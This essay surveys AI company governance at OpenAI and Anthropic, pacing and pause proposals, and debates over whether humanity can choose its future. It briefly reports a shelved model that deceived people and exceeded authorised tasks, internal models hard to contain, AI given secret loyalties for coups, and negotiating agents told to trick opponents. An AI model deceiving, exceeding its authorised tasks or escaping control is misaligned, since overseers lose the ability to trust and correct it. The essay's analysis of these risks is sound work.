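On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal power to do this without anyone else's consent. Within days, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

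OpenAI's staff refused to keep working under new leaders, unlike the officials in Weber's occupied countries. The directors could have held out, but they would have controlled a charity with hardly any researchers.

Safety was reportedly one reason for Altman's dismissal (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). But a law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI's new board concluded that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they were worried about product safety. The episode therefore shows who held power more clearly than whether the board was right to dismiss him.

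### What the regulators preserved

By the end of 2024, OpenAI wanted far more capital. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, it said investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Investors in two funding rounds could reportedly reclaim about $26.6 billion if the company did not end the charity's control by certain dates.

OpenAI planned to end its charity's control of the company, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, could have blocked the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control. The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps on profit and gave the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about a quarter of the company. The foundation appoints every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto decisions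 on safety grounds.

Investors got ordinary shares, and the regulators preserved the charity's formal control. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that this control may mean little in practice, because Altman chose the current board and nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on it. For the charity's control to matter, directors would have to be willing to veto launches they had approved for the company. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left, sued OpenAI, but a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026.

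### A trust that others can overrule

In 2021 seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic and made it a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a further safeguard, a body of five people with no financial interest in the company who choose a growing share of its directors. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, as Kingston noted in an online discussion.

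A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this as a failsafe and says the required majority grows over time, as the technology becomes more powerful. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that such an agreement could easily leave the trustees without real power, even if nobody meant it to.

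Fried regards the failsafe as a strength. He and Idan Reiter compared the two AI companies with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, independent directors kept the power to protect its social mission, and Unilever could not easily remove them. In 2021 they refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors harmed investors and got the opposite of what they wanted, much as OpenAI's board did. Fried expects trustees whom investors can remove to back down before a dispute reaches that point.

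That may protect the company, but it does less for the company's mission, because trustees who can be removed can insist only on what investors will tolerate and may never risk a revolt. Trustees who cannot be removed may provoke one, as OpenAI's board did. Three companies are too few to show which kind of trustee works better.

Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public changed the balance of control again. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust still elects most of the directors, but a single new share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to insulate them from shareholder pressure. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg,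 Elon Musk* that the share follows the public's votes if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. If he is right, they are a greater threat to the trust's power than outside investors are.

Even without votes, investors can put pressure on Anthropic. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has about $131 billion on hand and has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. It can meet those commitments only if customers and investors keep paying, so its founders depend on investors much as governments do in Block's account.

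### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such a commitment made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

A promise to pause matters most when competitors do not pause, so dropping it for that reason removed the protection when keeping it would have required a sacrifice. Anthropic's defenders reply that stopping alone could make the world less safe. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gave the example that if AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only a 60% chance when a rival gets there first, Anthropic would double the chance of a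 bad outcome by dropping out. The argument is valid, but any company that considers itself the most careful can use it, and if they all do, none of them stops.

*The Trust*, an anonymous blog post, points out that Anthropic abandoned the commitment seven weeks before the trust's directors gained their majority. The decision therefore cannot show whether such a majority would have kept the commitment. But the majority had been in place for six months by the October share filing, and on Mowshowitz's reading Anthropic still intended to slow down only if the whole industry did.

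### What a six-week delay buys

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the events of the previous few months had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and he wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

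The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these steps would achieve. It used its own computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results:

| Measure | What it postpones | By how long |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
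| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all office work | About 3.5–5 months |

On this estimate, each week of the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 8 to 12 hours, because Anthropic stopped one training run but continued its research. Later training can then use the improvements made during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

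The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each new model in turn. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 126-day delay is well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain from pacing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop.

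These forecasts measure only how long capabilities are delayed. Six weeks of security work may still be worth a great deal if it prevents the theft of a powerful model. But the estimate also bears on how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic lost only two or three days of progress, its position relative to competitors barely changed.

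Investors don't seem to have minded, as Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relayed in *AI*. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of training and would have used its computers for something else anyway. Outsiders can't tell without seeing how Anthropic used its chips during those weeks.

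### Restraint and alarm in late 2026

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

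This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's internal checks can work, since staff ran a test, disliked the result and stopped a launch. But it was not a very hard test of those checks, because customers do not want an AI agent that lies to them or exceeds its instructions, so safety and profit largely favoured the same decision. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be a model that the safety team considered dangerous even though customers were eager to use it.

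Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported on 24 November that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release the strongest models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. A model that helps with research can indeed do damage without reaching a customer, which is a reason to restrain training as well as release.

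Six days earlier, a statement organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety had called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise dropped in February. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster (The Next Web, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). Signers with such different views probably had different complaints, so their number is better evidence of how widely people distrust Anthropic than of what the company should change.

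Amodei gave the company's side in his essay twelve days after the statement. He conceded many mistakes but wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also described what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually take more interest in the practice.

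Competition can reward care in this way, but only for practices that recruits notice and value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, which makes its rivals race too. He thinks even the standard Anthropic sets is far too low to justify the racing.

### Laws that would bind every company

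Employees of these companies have asked for help, much as the Staffordshire potters did in 1863. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing this automation. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Amodei and Jain signed.

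Amodei has since proposed a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests, give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. He also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have little reason to ask for either.

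The waiting period would need careful drafting. Amodei proposes it only for models with "significantly greater capabilities", although Lifland's estimate generously assumes that it covers every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, a company could avoid the wait by making ten small improvements instead of one large one, much as mill owners used relays to evade the Factory Acts. Evaluators inside the company could catch this more easily than an inspector who visited once a year.

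OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to lower perplexity below a set level until they could understand and monitor their models better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but warn that developers could game the limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

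In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The title of a critical article in Reason (2026), *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, suggests that those traits are hard to choose. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Amodei also calls the full form of this dangerous for any company to attempt, although Mowshowitz reads the October filing as showing that using AI to improve AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan. Amodei's warning and that plan are compatible only if someone can say where the full form begins.

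President Donald Trump's position in November made either law unlikely. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*). Even if Congress created a new department, a hostile president could weaken it without a repeal, because US agencies tend to follow the people appointed to run them.

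The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down, with little preparation. That would solve the problem of competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, but not between the United States and China. Amodei estimates that China's best models are at most 6 to 12 months behind America's. Lifland argues that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, so the two countries would need an agreement. Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither possible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

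### Competition, weak checks or a change of mind

Competition best explains OpenAI's restructurings. In 2019 and 2025, the company needed more capital than its existing rules could attract. Weak internal checks better explain the failure to remove Altman, because the board had every legal power it needed but could not make the staff accept its decision. Anthropic's reversals are harder to classify. Kaplan blamed competitors for the February reversal, but competition alone would not have led Amodei to delay a training run in November.

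Each explanation leads to different expectations:

| Main cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Competition | Companies slow down when they are far ahead, or when a law binds their rivals too |
| Weak checks | Minutes show directors or trustees objecting and losing, and companies with stronger checks but the same rivals show more restraint |
| A sincere change of mind | Private reasons match public ones, and policies follow new evidence about risk even when that is expensive |

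The November delay somewhat supports the third explanation, since Anthropic acted alone a month after indicating that it would not. The evidence would be much stronger if the company had lost several months of its lead as a result. A binding law would be the best test of the first explanation. If companies that blame their rivals then spent heavily to weaken the law, competition would look more like an excuse. Lawsuits may help test the second, because they can force insiders to testify, as some of OpenAI's former directors did in Musk's case.

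Sincerity is the hardest to judge, because competition can also change who works at a company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and more safety researchers left after 2023. Those who stayed may sincerely believe in moving fast, but these departures could have changed the company's outlook without anyone changing their mind. A researcher could check whether this happened by comparing what the same people said before and after a policy changed, and by asking those who left what they had objected to.

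## Whether AI could let humanity choose its direction

Each company racing to build AI can say that it would slow down if the others did, so the industry may move at a pace that none of them would have chosen. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023) asks whether the whole world could similarly end up in an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes it in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The term excludes compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied and competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

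### The farmers who won

Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming, which produces more food per acre than hunting and gathering. Suppose a valley can feed 50 foragers or 1,000 farmers. Even if each forager could fight off five farmers, the farmers would win the valley. Over thousands of years, most hunter-gatherers were driven out, died or started farming. Yet early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody decided to make the change.

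Ancient DNA supports part of this account, since it shows that migrating farmers largely replaced the foragers in much of Europe. In other places foragers took up farming themselves, perhaps because they wanted the extra food. Whether humanity would have chosen farming also depends on whose choice counts. Many foragers might have rejected it if they had known what it would do to them, but few people today would vote to undo it.

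Modern countries seem to have more freedom than those foragers. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably slow their growth. Assadi suspects that such freedom is temporary. People can tolerate disadvantages while they are far richer than survival requires, but that surplus will disappear if growth ends and the population keeps rising. Technology is also now changing so fast that competition has little time to weed out inefficient practices before conditions change again.

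Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described what such weeding out might do to minds. He imagined uploads, which are working copies of human brains in computers. To save money, they hire specialised software to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally to make decisions about their own lives. Uploads that prefer to keep a whole mind are less efficient and lose out to those that don't. The result could be a rich and busy society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom offered this as a possibility rather than a prediction, to show that past progress does not guarantee that evolution will keep producing things people value.

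### Three ways out and a lower bound

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong coordination between states could do the same, as the ozone treaty did for one group of chemicals. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its rivals. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, for example, could keep hunting and gathering as long as no farmers had ships that could reach them.

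If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

With invented figures of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, this gives

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The true figure could be higher, because even a world government might fail to control competition or might collapse after a few centuries.

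The bound holds only if nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. Competition might happen to lead somewhere that people would have chosen anyway, as it does when restaurants compete by cooking well. If the chance of that is 20%, the bound falls to 0.21 × 0.8, or about 0.17. The calculation also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. If that chance is 10%, it alone would reduce 0.21 to about 0.19.

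The word "given" in the formula matters because states that never manage to form a government probably distrust one another, which makes their treaties more likely to fail as well. Overlooking this and using 0.4 for the second figure would give only 0.14.

Assadi concludes that people can dismiss an evolutionary future only if they are very confident that at least one condition will hold. That is correct, but three moderate opinions can combine to give great confidence. A reader who gives each condition a 20% chance of failing gets a bound of only 0.8%. The formula is therefore more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling who is right.

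### From blind forces to deliberate steering

In *The Choice Transition* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas are more optimistic that somebody will eventually choose humanity's direction. Douglas also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The two describe physics, biological evolution and culture as a series of forces without foresight, each of which produced the next. People can look ahead, but so far they do it well only for projects of moderate size, such as a vaccination campaign. On a larger scale, unplanned results still dominate. For example, millions of people who like eating meat and ordinary market forces have produced factory farms that many of those people find repugnant.

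Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use "Choice Transition" for a lasting change after which deliberate steering decides which new forces can become powerful. It would require a person, group or coalition that has enough power, understands how such forces arise, cares about the distant future and can act in a coordinated way. That could be a dictator or a democracy with well-informed voters. They think such a transition is very likely at some point and unlikely to be reversible. The claim that it is very likely is the weaker of the two because, as they admit, the world may keep getting more complicated faster than anyone learns to understand it.

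AI could help humanity choose its direction sooner by improving forecasts and making agreements easier to negotiate. It could also concentrate power, or AI systems could end up choosing the direction themselves. Another risk is that AI may intensify competition. A company today can keep some scruples because its rivals cannot expand overnight and have owners and staff with scruples of their own. Rivals run by AI might be able to expand that quickly and might have no people with scruples to restrain them.

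AI could improve foresight and still leave people with less control, because it may also speed up research. Suppose a government can foresee the next two years of change in an industry and needs one year to pass a law. AI doubles what the government can foresee to four years of change at the old pace, but also makes the industry change ten times as fast. The government now has less than five months' warning, which is too little time to pass the law.

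### A single power at the top

Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that only a "singleton" could control evolution in the long run. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defined this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

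He starts from the idea that a government could protect people who want more from life than efficiency by taxing those who do not. Suppose people who make time for art and friendship increase their wealth by 5% a year, and people who only work increase theirs by 8%. The government can even this out by taking about 2.8% of the workers' wealth each year, since 1.08 × 0.972 ≈ 1.05. If it spends the money on concerts, the whole country grows by 5%. A neighbouring country full of untaxed workers grows by 8%, and if the two start out equal, it is about four times as rich after 50 years. The tax therefore removes the competition within the country but not between countries. A singleton would avoid competition between countries because it would have no neighbours.

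The strength of this argument depends on how much the protected way of life slows growth. If the gap in annual growth were 0.3 percentage points instead of 3, the neighbour would be only about 15% richer after 50 years. The Nordic countries have paid for long holidays and generous pensions for decades without falling far behind.

Bostrom also uses "singleton" broadly, to cover a world republic, a world dictatorship, an all-powerful machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. Most of what Assadi calls strong coordination would therefore count as a singleton if it lasted. The two mainly disagree about whether a strong defensive advantage could make a singleton unnecessary.

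In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander hoped for an AI that would rule the whole universe like a gardener and tend it according to human values. He acknowledged that central control carries the risk of another Stalin.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander was too pessimistic because he assumed that people are entirely selfish. It suggests that the outcome might change if they were only 95% selfish. We can test this with his own fish-farming example, in which a filter costs a farmer $300 a month, saves him $1 and saves his 999 neighbours $1 each. If he values a neighbour's dollar at five cents, the filter is worth about $51 to him, so he still leaves it off, though he would run one that cost $50. A little kindness can therefore solve problems of this sort when the fix is cheap, but expensive fixes still need an agreement.

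A singleton would also remove some protections people have now. Bostrom points out that when a single state goes bad, its people can emigrate, reformers can copy better societies abroad, and rivals may overtake it. None of this would help against a bad singleton. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that a world dictatorship could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Earth: A Status Report* that competition on the largest scale has so far been the only robust cure for institutions that decay from within.

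Bostrom replies that a good singleton might deliberately keep many different societies inside it. But those societies would last only as long as the singleton wanted them, whereas Sweden today can differ from the United States without anyone's permission.

### Who steers whom

The writer C. S. Lewis made a more basic objection in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is the power of some people over others, including those not yet born. If one generation learned to shape human nature, every later generation would be weaker, because its makers would have decided what it wanted. Lewis called these makers the Conditioners and expected "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions".

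Parents and teachers have always shaped children, but Lewis thought they used to pass on a morality that they themselves were bound by. The Conditioners, he thought, would be bound by no morality and would choose one for other people, for purposes those people knew nothing about.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies Lewis's argument to AI in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Engineers who align an AI system decide what it will value, and those values may guide the world for a very long time. Even a vote by everyone alive would not fully answer Lewis's argument, because future generations could not take part. If people continued to be born at today's rate of roughly 130 million a year for a million years, they would outnumber the eight billion voters by about 16,000 to one.

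Carlsmith thinks Lewis never properly faced the possibility that there is no objective morality. If there is none, the old birds were also passing on preferences, even if they believed otherwise. Refusing to choose an AI system's values doesn't avoid the problem, because training for profit would then shape them. Lewis's distinction is still useful in practice, because people can ask whether those who set the rules also have to obey them, and whether later generations can change them. A generation that fixed its values for ever would steer the world once and prevent everyone after it from changing the goal.

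Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists explicitly temporary commitments among its ways of keeping options open. For example, countries could agree on rules for mining the Moon that expire after 20 years unless renewed. This works only if nobody becomes strong enough in the meantime to dictate the new rules. Preventing autocracy after AGI arrives is also on the essay's list.

Another essay in Carlsmith's series examines Alexander's wish for a gardener. People who fear AI often describe it as a voracious agent that wants to rule the universe, and then hope for an equally powerful ruler with better values. Carlsmith does not consider the two equivalent, because what power is for matters enormously. But he warns that people who theorise about agents simply competing to achieve their goals can overlook the lessons of twentieth-century dictatorships about checks and balances,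 individual rights and tolerance. He also says it is an open empirical question how badly goodness does in competition. If it does fairly well, the case for risking a gardener is much weaker.

Anarchists such as Gillis would argue that whoever builds the tools of coordination gains the means to rule. But Gillis also thinks technology tends to favour resistance, because a ruler has to defend every weak point while rebels need to find only one. A free community would have the same disadvantage as the ruler, since it would have to defend its own power stations and water supply against anyone who wanted to dominate it.

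*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could free a would-be ruler from needing soldiers and officials. A head of state or company could order AI workers to be loyal to him personally. An insider could give AI systems a secret loyalty that remains after the government or army starts using them. Or a small group could keep the strongest models to itself and use them to plan a coup or write cyberweapons.

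Davidson and his colleagues argue from mechanisms rather than past cases, since no known coup has followed this pattern. But such a coup might need only a few conspirators. Under Anthropic's 2026 share filing, for instance, seven founders have just over half the votes on most company matters. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the same capabilities. Sharing capabilities brings back some competition, but that may be worth accepting so that someone is able to resist.

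### Steering by many parties

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think some of the best outcomes would begin with a broad coalition that learns to steer before any single party can seize control. They doubt this is feasible yet, but AI might make it so. In *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2026) propose tools for this, including ones that track how reliable sources are, point out manipulative language, anticipate problems and help people coordinate. They also propose personal advisers called "angels-on-the-shoulder".

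Such tools might help people reach deals that secrecy now prevents. Suppose a town would pay up to £9 million for a factory upstream to stop polluting its river, and the factory would stop for as little as £6 million. Both could gain from a deal, but each hides its limit to get a better price, and the talks may collapse. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest that AI negotiators could see both sides' confidential records, agree on a price such as the midpoint of £7.5 million, and then be deleted so that nothing leaked. The negotiators would need the records because either side could lie about its limit. If the town claimed it could pay only £6.5 million, the midpoint would fall to £6.25 million.

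Parties also have to trust one another to keep a deal. Assadi describes two countries that agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and so divide a disputed territory 60 to 40. The first country may then use its new resources to demand more. One remedy is for each country to leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if it breaks the agreement. If cheating brings £4 billion and inspectors detect it with probability p, the deposit D deters cheating when

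p × D > £4 billion.

If inspectors catch 40% of violations, the deposit must be more than £10 billion. If AI helped them catch 80%, just over £5 billion would be enough, and more countries could afford to sign.

The inspectors would have to be trustworthy. In 2015 an annual competition for deceptive computer programs set a task with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. Entrants had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear warheads honestly but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could use such a program to get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Large AI models are harder to inspect than ordinary code, so two rivals might find it even harder to trust an AI inspector that one of them had built.

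Researchers have tested AI as a mediator between people who disagree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members criticise the statement with the best predicted rankings, and the system writes a revised version.

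More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points on average, which is like four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly divided issue. People who exchanged opinions without a mediator did not move closer together in this way.

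This is good evidence that AI can help strangers find wording that most of them accept. But the participants had little to lose by agreeing, whereas a government that signs a treaty may give up weapons or income. The system also did not check whether the participants' opinions were based on facts, so a group could agree on something false.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, describes a larger but more artificial test of negotiation between AI agents. People competed by writing instructions for agents, which then negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. Warm agents tended to do better overall, and dominant ones were especially good at getting a larger share for themselves. Some entrants told their agents to trick opponents into revealing their strategies. A small country with a weaker model might therefore do worse against a rich rival's AI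 than it would with human diplomats.

Easier bargaining also helps people whose agreements harm others. Firms that secretly fix prices and officers who plan a coup need to trust one another and detect broken promises, just as countries that sign a treaty do. An AI that let strangers make reliable promises in private would help all of them. Governments that want to allow treaties but prevent cartels would have to decide which secret agreements AI may help people make, and would need some way to detect the others.
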